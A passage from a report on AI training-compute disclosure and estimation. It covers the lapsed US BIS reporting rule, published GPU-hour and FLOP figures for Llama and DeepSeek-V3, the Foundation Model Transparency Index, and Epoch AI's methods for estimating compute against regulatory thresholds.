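Some commenters proposed sources of evidence other than developers' own reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential reporting channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary reporting channel for employees and third parties. A registry would have helped BIS check the chip count in a hardware-based estimate, and employees could have reported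 training runs that a company had left out. The Defense Production Act already allowed BIS to inspect records, but BIS's proposed rule contained no procedure for auditing a compute calculation.

### The revocation and what remained

BIS had not finalised the rule when Biden left office, and the quarterly reports never began. Its autumn 2024 agenda had listed the rule at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

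The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 unchanged. BIS kept the rule on its spring 2025 agenda, again at the final stage, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows, but an agenda entry does not require any company to report.

Bullock had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration chose to drop them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Trump could cancel an executive order on his own but would have needed Congress to repeal a statute.

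The survey was confidential, so the public never received any compute figures from it and lost little information when the duty ended. Outsiders also cannot judge how good the reports were. BIS published its definition of training only after the survey, so two companies could have counted their compute differently in their replies, and no one outside the government can tell whether BIS noticed and corrected such differences.

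BIS could have told the public more while keeping individual companies' reports confidential. Bullock notes that earlier section 705 surveys usually led to a long written assessment of an industry, and BIS had produced one on AI in 1994. It could have published the number of companies that replied and the number of runs above 10^26 without naming any company. With so few companies involved, rivals might have guessed who was behind a count of one or two, but saying that every company it surveyed had replied would have carried little risk.

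California's SB 53 later adopted the 10^26 threshold. Trump's 2026 executive order on advanced AI (EO 14409) expanded voluntary oversight but did not restore the compulsory reports.

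## 2023 and 2024: the figures that open-weight developers published

While the US government was collecting confidential reports, a few developers of open-weight models published their compute figures. They had less to lose by doing so than OpenAI or Google, because rivals could already download their models and count the parameters. A compute total could still reveal the amount of training data, but Meta and DeepSeek published that too.

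Such disclosure was still unusual. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) examined 897 models in Epoch AI's database and found both the training time and the number of chips, which together give total GPU-hours, for only 131 (15%).

### What the documents report

Meta first published chip time to help estimate carbon emissions. *LLaMA* (February 2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, estimates that the company used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about five months to develop them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) gives GPU-hours for each size of the next generation, again in a table of emissions.

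*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOP to pre-train its 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three sizes in the family and gives GPU-hours instead of FLOP.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the GPU-hours and dollar cost of training in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on a 65-billion-parameter open-source model, breaks down emissions by stage and includes a training cost that the other documents do not list separately.

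| Model and document | Unit | Value | Stages covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA family, paper | A100 chips and time | 2,048 for about 5 months | Development of all the models | Described as an estimate |
| Llama 2 70B, paper | A100-hours | 1,720,320 | Pre-training | Total GPU time |
| Llama 2 family, paper | A100-hours | 3,311,616 | Pre-training, including an unreleased model | Sum of four models |
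| Llama 3.1 405B, paper | FLOP | 3.8×10^25 | Pre-training | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 405B, model card | H100-hours | 30.84 million | "Training", not defined | Total GPU time |
| Llama 3.1 family, model card | H100-hours | 39.3 million | "Training", not defined | Sum of three models |
| DeepSeek-V3, paper | H800-hours | 2.788 million | Pre-training, context extension and post-training | Sum of three stages |
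| DeepSeek-V3, paper | US dollars | $5.576 million | The same | GPU-hours × an assumed $2 |
| K2 65B, paper | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 165.9, 49.8 and 4.2 | Pre-training, loss spikes and fine-tuning | Energy × 0.385 tonnes per megawatt-hour |

### Why readers cannot compare the figures directly

The amount of computation in a chip-hour depends on the chip. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million H800-hours, 62% more than the 1.72 million A100-hours that Llama 2 70B took, but by the architecture formula it used about four times as much compute. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about three times the peak speed of an A100, and DeepSeek trained partly in a faster 8-bit format.

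Figures for the same chip can also mislead if they cover different stages. The first Llama models' five months on 2,048 A100s would be about 7.5 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout. That is more than twice the 3.3 million that Touvron and colleagues report for all of Llama 2, even though Meta trained each Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens and the first models on only 1 to 1.4 trillion. The earlier figure probably covers the whole development period, and the later one only pre-training.

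The Llama 3.1 model card mentions pre-training and fine-tuning but gives GPU-hours for "training" without specifying whether they include both. Meta's card for Llama 4 is clearer. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), it reports 5.0 million H100-hours of pre-training for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick.

Compute totals for a family of models can include unreleased models. The Llama 2 model card lists three sizes, but its total of 3.3 million GPU-hours also covers a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, that the card does not mention. Meta trained this model but held it back for lack of time to test its safety. It accounts for 31% of the total.

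Readers can also mistake a model family's total for a single model's. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, attributed all 39.3 million GPU-hours of the Llama 3.1 family to the 405B model, overstating that model's figure by 27%. It also reported 16.55 trillion training tokens, the amount Meta had calculated from its scaling laws for a model of about this size, but Meta used 15.6 trillion.

A FLOP total doesn't depend on the type of chip used, but readers still need to know how the developer calculated it. Meta's 3.8×10^25 matches the simple formula, so it is probably an architecture-based estimate, which counts only the operations training required. GPU-hours also include time when chips were idle or repeating lost work, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists more than 400 interruptions during pre-training, many of them due to faulty GPUs. This may partly explain why converting the card's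 GPU-hours at the 38% to 43% utilisation Meta reports gives a somewhat higher total.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to pre-train its largest model as almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, which gave readers a rough FLOP figure for Llama 2 a year after its release. The paper puts Llama 2's training data at 1.8 trillion tokens, while Touvron and colleagues put it at 2 trillion. That difference alone changes an architecture-based estimate for Llama 2 70B by about a tenth.

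Most of the figures in the table also leave out experiments and failures, and the size of the omission varies. To choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained a series of small models on at most 10^22 FLOP each. Thirty-eight runs at that limit would add 1% to the published total, so leaving out these particular experiments probably makes little difference.

Failed training can matter far more. During K2's pre-training, the developers ran into loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error that can force a team to discard recent work and resume from an earlier copy of the model. *LLM360 K2* attributes 49.8 tonnes of emissions to these spikes, on top of 165.9 tonnes for pre-training itself. Because the paper calculates emissions from energy use at a fixed rate, the spikes also added 30% to energy use. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of V3. The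 Llama tables have no separate line for such losses, so readers cannot tell whether Meta had none, included them in the GPU-hours or left them out.

The compute figure for one model can also leave out the compute used to train another model that helped improve it. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama 3.1 models during post-training. The model card lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for the smallest, the 8B model, but that model also benefited from the 30.84 million used to train the 405B model.

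### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek gave the clearest account of its GPU-hours. Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Context extension, further training that lets a model handle longer texts, took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

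The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* then multiplies the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. The dollar figure is therefore only a conversion of the GPU-hours. It does not measure what DeepSeek spent on its cluster, and it excludes the cost of salaries and data.

In the report's next sentence, DeepSeek notes that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek gave no estimate for the excluded work, so readers could not correct the total. The abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's "full training" without mentioning the exclusions.

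In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and V3's cost figure began to circulate far beyond the report's readers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) notes that reports that DeepSeek had nearly matched the best models at a small fraction of their training cost drew wide popular attention. The $5.6 million figure covered only V3's final training run, at an assumed price, and did not include R1's own training. Many people nevertheless took it to be the whole cost of developing such a model, and some took it to be the cost of R1.

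The mistake persisted because the figure is easy to compare with other dollar amounts. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, compares the $5.6 million with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "$5–6M" with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI had withheld the details needed to calculate GPT-4's cost, so the comparison is between a developer's narrow calculation and an outsider's estimate. If the OpenAI figures include experiments, staff or chip purchases, the ratio of ten or twenty to one overstates DeepSeek's advantage.

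DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours have also been misreported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI systems that write research reports, records one statement that the model took "2,788M" GPU-hours. That is a thousand times too many, and would have taken DeepSeek's cluster about 155 years. An automated fact-checker flagged the error but wrongly added that the $5.6 million training cost was a community estimate absent from DeepSeek's paper. The human reviewer accepted the verdict without correcting the explanation.

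*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures altogether, but the reported GPU-hours are at least plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the size of the model and its training data, roughly 10% below the reported number. It predicts a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumes a lower price for computation. Such differences in assumed price are a good reason to compare models by GPU-hours or FLOP instead of dollars.

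*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3's final training run used about an eleventh of the GPU-hours, which is good evidence that DeepSeek had found a more efficient method. The $5.6 million figure excludes the research behind that method, so it does not show that a newcomer could have found the method for that amount.

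### The 2024 Index

Meta and DeepSeek decided for themselves what to publish, whereas the second Foundation Model Transparency Index tested whether companies would disclose more if asked. For the 2023 edition, the researchers had searched for public information. For the second, described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they began contacting companies in December 2023. They asked 19 companies for a report on their leading model that addressed each of the same 100 indicators. Fourteen agreed, while 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not take part.

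The scoring worked as before, but over several weeks of emails and video calls, the companies could now contest their scores, clarify their answers or add information. Each company approved its final report before the researchers published it in May 2024.

The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. On the seven compute indicators, it rose from 17% to 51%, one of the largest gains in any area. Cohere and Inflection, which scored badly on compute in 2023, were absent in 2024, but this explains little of the gain, because the 2023 average without them would still have been 20%. Six companies gave new information about how much compute they had used, four about energy, four about the duration of development and three about hardware.

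AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, changed the most. Its compute score for its Jurassic-2 model rose from zero in 2023 to six out of seven in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's report *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives the model's training compute as 6.00×10^23 FLOP and lists 768 A100s, 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips, eight weeks of development, and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of energy. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed 8.2×10^23 FLOP for Palmyra-X, along with its hardware, energy use and emissions.

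Both companies published these figures while keeping their models' weights private. However, both models were small by the standards of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, released two months later, was trained with more than 40 times as much compute as either.

### Why asking worked, and where it did not

The request replaced a vague expectation of openness with a specific question. A company that had never considered publishing a FLOP total now had to provide one or leave a visible gap in a report bearing its name, and it knew that competitors were answering the same question. Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

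Asking companies also brought out information that they were willing to share but that researchers could not find. On average, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Without this information, the average score would have been about 44.

Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about crediting the Index with changes in disclosure, since companies rarely explain why they change what they publish. But the Index almost certainly led AI21 to disclose its compute figures, which first appeared in the company's answers to it.

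But the Index could not force companies to answer. OpenAI took part, but the only new information it provided was about detecting machine-generated content, and it kept the compute used for GPT-4 secret. The method worked best on companies that had no strong objection to disclosure, which were not the ones training the largest models.

Companies also chose which model to report on. The researchers asked for the one that combined the greatest resources, capabilities and impact on society, but had no way to check the choice. They acknowledge that a company could have picked its most transparent model to raise its score. A high score for one model therefore does not show that the company discloses as much about its other models.

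The scoring was also lenient. The indicator requires a company to make clear what its figure covers, but AI21 received the FLOP point for stating only a number, 6.00×10^23. The report describes three stages of training elsewhere, but readers cannot tell whether the figure covers all of them.

The researchers also did not verify the numbers. Writer reported training on 1,024 A100s for 74 days and gave the total as 910,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the chips by the hours in 74 days gives 1.8 million, almost exactly twice as many. The larger number fits Writer's energy figure of 812 megawatt-hours better, because it implies about 450 watts per chip, which is reasonable for a 400-watt chip with some overhead. The smaller number implies nearly 900 watts. Whichever number is wrong, the error was still in the published paper after scoring, discussion and the company's own approval.

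The Foundation Model Transparency Index (2024) recommends on its website that developers publish a similar report for every major model, but the companies had agreed to publish only one.

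## How outsiders check a published figure or estimate a missing one

Meta and DeepSeek published the parameter counts, training tokens and GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can calculate each model's training compute once from parameters and tokens and again from GPU-hours, then compare the results. For most other leading models, outsiders have to estimate compute from interviews, leaks, test scores and satellite photographs.

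Epoch AI does much of this work, and its public database had more than 3,700 models as of 24 November 2026, according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch AI records the developer's published total if there is one. Otherwise, it calculates the number of operations from the model's design and data or, failing that, from the hardware and training time. If it lacks the information for either method, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests, or from what the developer spent and which chips it had.

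### Two published figures, checked

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters count. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) = 3.79×10^25 FLOP

Meta probably calculated its published 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the same formula. The GPU-hours are a better test, because Meta got them from running the machines. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, 30.84 million GPU-hours would produce:

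(30.84×10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89×10^14) = 1.10×10^26 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives the utilisation that would make both figures true, about 35%.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Applying the formula to the active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.29×10^24 FLOP. The comparable hardware figure is the 2.664 million H800-hours used for pre-training. The better-known total of 2.788 million includes later stages, whose tokens are not among the 14.8 trillion. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the formats DeepSeek used.

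| Model and number format | Architecture-based estimate | GPU-hours | Compute at full peak speed | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 3.79×10^25 FLOP | 30.84 million | 1.10×10^26 FLOP | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit | 3.29×10^24 FLOP | 2.664 million | 9.5×10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 3.29×10^24 FLOP | 2.664 million | 1.9×10^25 FLOP | 17% |

Llama's implied utilisation of 35% is normal for a large run, though Meta reports 38% to 43%. Erben and colleagues include attention and get 4.06×10^25 FLOP, which raises the implied utilisation to 37%. Interruptions probably explain little of the remaining gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures lowered Llama 3's utilisation by only 1%. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training, which would lower the implied utilisation. On Meta's 16,384 H100s, the GPU-hours come to 78 days,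 which is plausible because large runs usually last two to four months.

For DeepSeek-V3, the calculated utilisation is 35% using the GPU's 16-bit speed and 17% using its 8-bit speed. Neither is quite right, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and the rest in longer formats. The choice of speed matters more to a reader who has only the GPU-hours and must guess the utilisation. Assuming 40%, that reader would estimate 3.8×10^24 FLOP from the 16-bit speed and 7.6×10^24 from the 8-bit speed.

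When a chip uses several number formats at once and their shares can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit speed and 60% utilisation, the top of their usual range, would give 1.1×10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU threshold, while the total calculated from the model's architecture is a third of the threshold.

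The comparison is useful for catching mistakes. For example, using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the calculation would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP, three times what the chips could have done at full 8-bit speed. Developers can run the same comparison, and *Thomson* presents the architecture formula as an independent check on its hardware-based total.

But both calculations rely on figures the developer chose to publish. If a company understated its token count and its GPU-hours by the same proportion, the implied utilisation would still look normal. Only outside evidence, or a regulator with access to the company's records, could reveal the understatement.

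Besides the average difference of 1.4 times across 23 models, Erben and colleagues cite 2022 work that found the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. That is close enough to tell whether most models fall above or below a threshold. But these comparisons are weak evidence of how accurate estimates are for models whose developers disclose almost nothing.

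### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch AI labels each entry by how far the recorded value could be from the true one. Each label represents a 90% confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the interval.

| Label | Margin either way | Typical basis | Interval around 5×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | A reported total, or an estimate in which only utilisation is a guess | 1.7×10^25 to 1.5×10^26 |
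| Likely | Factor of 10 | Several details are ambiguous | 5×10^24 to 5×10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 1.6×10^24 to 1.6×10^27 |

The intervals are wide compared with the distance between legal thresholds. An estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP falls between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, but even the "Confident" interval extends above 10^26.

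Missing details can give an entry a worse label, as happened with the medical model MedBERT. Its developers reported one week of training on one V100 GPU, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those two details could change the total by a factor of four, so Epoch AI uses MedBERT as an example of the label "Likely".

Each confidence label covers parameters, dataset size and compute, and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. Labels are also judgements, and Epoch AI has labelled the same GPT-4 estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP in two ways. The method page gives it as an example of "Speculative", because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration, but a later table labels it "Likely". The estimate is at least consistent with the roughly 25,000 A100s that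 OpenAI reportedly used, which would have needed about 90 days at 35% utilisation.

A total that a developer reports directly counts as "Confident" because there is nothing left to estimate, whether or not anyone has checked it. None of the labels therefore measures whether the developer reported the figure honestly.

### Inferring compute from test scores

If a developer publishes neither the design nor the hardware, outsiders can still estimate training compute from the model's public test scores. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

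To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known totals one at a time and estimated each total from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about a third below the known total of 3.8×10^25. For Qwen2.5-72B, it gave 1.5×10^25 instead of 7.9×10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

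The shape of the curve makes the method less precise for the best models. Suppose that a benchmark score s, as a share of full marks, follows

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k sets the steepness. The slope is k · s · (1 − s), which shrinks towards zero as s approaches 1. With an invented k of 2, one extra percentage point changes the compute estimate by about 5% for a model that scores 50%, but by about 27% for one that scores 95%.

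Developers also learn to train models more efficiently, so a newer model can match the score of an older one that used far more compute. Curves fitted to old models therefore overestimate the training compute of new ones. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but still declined to give a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because of this problem. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better on tests partly because they compute for longer while answering. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for the models people most want to know about.

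Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the videos from Sora and Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch judged that both models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Inferring compute from money and chips

Outsiders can also estimate compute from an executive's remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. This ninefold range runs from just above the EU threshold to California's. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined a known training cost with the prices of the cloud company Scaleway and got 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour than Scaleway's prices,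 the estimate would fall to the EU threshold.

A company's total spending is a much less precise guide to training compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy about 7×10^27 FLOP, 70 times California's threshold. Anthropic also has to run experiments and serve its customers, so a single training run could have used only part of that compute.

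Evidence about a particular cluster is more useful. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Its evidence for the cluster included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch used these figures to estimate OpenAI's spending, but they can also be used to estimate training compute. At 40% utilisation, the low values give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the high values give 5.6×10^26. Chip count and training time are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the uncertainty from them is probably narrower than this range.

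Sometimes a supplier or an executive reveals one of the factors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 units of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The units are GPUs in the article's headline but server racks in its text. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so the two readings differ by a factor of 72. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resolved the discrepancy by describing the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

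With the B200 speed used in *Thomson* and 40% utilisation, 100,000 such GPUs would perform about 8×10^24 FLOP a day and pass 10^26 in 13 days. A run of two to four months would reach roughly 5×10^26 to 9×10^26, or more if OpenAI used a shorter number format. The chip count therefore makes it very likely that GPT-6 Astra is above California's threshold, but it does not give a total that can be compared with another model's. Brockman's remark also means that GPT-4.5 cannot have used more than 100,000 GPUs, which limits earlier estimates.

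### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its later table, which includes models released up to June 2026, gives different figures for several of them.

| Model | Mid-2025 list | Later table | Label in the later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | 3.8×10^26 | Likely |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.5×10^26 | Likely |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 | 2.7×10^25 | Speculative |
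| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | No figure | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | No figure | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | Not listed | 5.0×10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | Not listed | 6.6×10^25 | Speculative |

The GPT-4.5 figure rose almost sixfold, from 6.4×10^25 FLOP to well above 10^26. The old figure was based on benchmark scores, and the change is larger than the factor of five at the outer end of that method's 90% range. The old figure also looks too low given the cluster evidence, because even 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would have exceeded it at any utilisation above 21%.

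The benchmark method works especially poorly for GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that its release was widely seen as disappointing. The method assumes that a model scores about as well as its compute should allow, so it underestimates the compute of a model that scores worse. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the scores alone that the estimate was too low.

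The estimate for xAI's Grok 3 changed much less, by about a quarter. It had a firmer initial basis in training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure "Speculative". That label implies a range from 1.6×10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used, to 1.6×10^28. The top of the range is not credible, because the 100,000 H100s that xAI had in Memphis in July 2024 would have needed about 13 years to reach it at 40% utilisation. Information about a developer's chips can therefore rule out much of such a range.

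Outsiders can sometimes be more confident about which of two models used more training compute than about the figure for either one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the exact numbers are uncertain. It argues that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare, because its rivals were catching up or ahead, so OpenAI probably applied them to a smaller model.

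This is a plausible account of OpenAI's incentives, but OpenAI has published neither total. GPT-5's interval of 2×10^24 to 2×10^27 FLOP includes the estimate for GPT-4.5, so the intervals alone do not show which model used more compute. Under the old figure for GPT-4.5, the two models' training compute would have looked almost identical.

The later table has no compute figure for most closed models released since GPT-5, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has figures for open-weight models more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an estimate of 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. That estimate is labeled "Likely", so the model's actual training compute could be above or below the threshold.

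### Counting the models above a threshold

In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out, so the total could be as high as 55. It did not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

Sorting the 33 by the reasons given for including them shows how few rest on developers' own figures:

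| Main basis of the estimate | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware, time, cost or a stated ratio, sometimes with test scores | 8 | GPT-4, Grok 3, Mistral Large |
| Mainly test scores | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
| Comparison with other models and the developer's resources | 10 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

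Estimates for at most eight of the 33 models, about a quarter, are based on a total from the developer or on both inputs to the architecture formula. Meta also published a total for Llama 3.1 405B, though the list attributes its estimate to parameters and data. Epoch AI gave no number for eight of the ten models in the last row, only a judgement that each was probably above the threshold.

A developer's statement can still leave a model's training compute uncertain. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI never published GPT-4's total. Applying that percentage to the estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI still included the model, at 1.0×10^25, because it performed better than Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute.

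Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 were the only models on the mid-2025 list with estimates above 10^26 FLOP. In the later table, Epoch AI gives figures above 10^26 for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, but none for Claude Opus 4. More models may exceed that level, because the table covers only models with benchmark results and omits compute for most recent closed models. GPT-6 Astra came out after the newest model in the table.

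Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. A model counts as notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best of its time. The projection used notable models with known or estimated compute. In 2023, these made up 44 of the 70 notable models trained from scratch. Because there are so few compute figures for the newest closed models, outsiders will struggle to tell which of the three projections was closest.

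## 2024 and 2025: disagreement over which computation counts

Pre-training accounts for nearly all the training compute of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, but its share fell among leading models in 2024 and 2025. Developers now have a model write huge numbers of answers for reinforcement learning, use one model to produce training data for another, merge models they trained separately, and keep updating a model after release. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the total because they count different activities.

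Suppose a developer used the following compute to make one model:

| Activity | Compute |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 1×10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning: generating the answers | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | 1×10^26 FLOP |
| Experiments and failed runs | 3×10^26 FLOP |

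The total ranges from 6×10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone to 5.1×10^26 FLOP under the widest count, which is 8.5 times as much. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP lies between the two.

### Where the additional computation comes from

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about a third as much compute as learning from it. If the model learned once from every token it generated, generation would take a quarter of the total compute. Developers that discard many of the generated answers use a larger share of their compute for generation. The invented model uses twice as much compute for generation as for learning, so it generates six tokens for each one it learns from.

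Erben and colleagues give a far more extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11. A total that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

The best public evidence on the growth of reinforcement learning comes from DeepSeek. Post-training took about 0.2% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and about 20% of the compute for R1. Erben and colleagues warn that this is a single data point. When they wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of how it divided its compute. They also relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

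In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of total compute for the most advanced models. A pre-training share of 80% would fit that description, but one estimate for a model from January 2025 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI applied new post-training methods to a smaller model, suggests that post-training's share has kept growing, though OpenAI has published no figures.

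Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. The compute used to produce it depends on how many samples the developer discards, because a developer that keeps the best ten of 100 samples has still used compute to generate all 100. A developer that bought the data from another company may not know how many samples the seller rejected.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* separates the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and run the teacher to produce the outputs. It cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute. DistilBERT's own total greatly understates the computation behind its abilities.

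Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one, for example by averaging them. If two separately trained models took 6×10^25 FLOP each, counting both in full would give the merged model a total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. This total makes the merged model look more advanced than it is, because it would not be twice as capable as either original.

Continuous updates make it hard to know when to stop adding compute to a model's total. If a developer releases a model at 9.5×10^25 FLOP and then uses 2×10^24 a month for further reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 in the third month, although the model might have changed very little. The European Commission proposed in its April draft that a developer's changes to its own model should create a new model only if they used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25,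 that is about 3×10^24 FLOP, so no single monthly update would create a new model.

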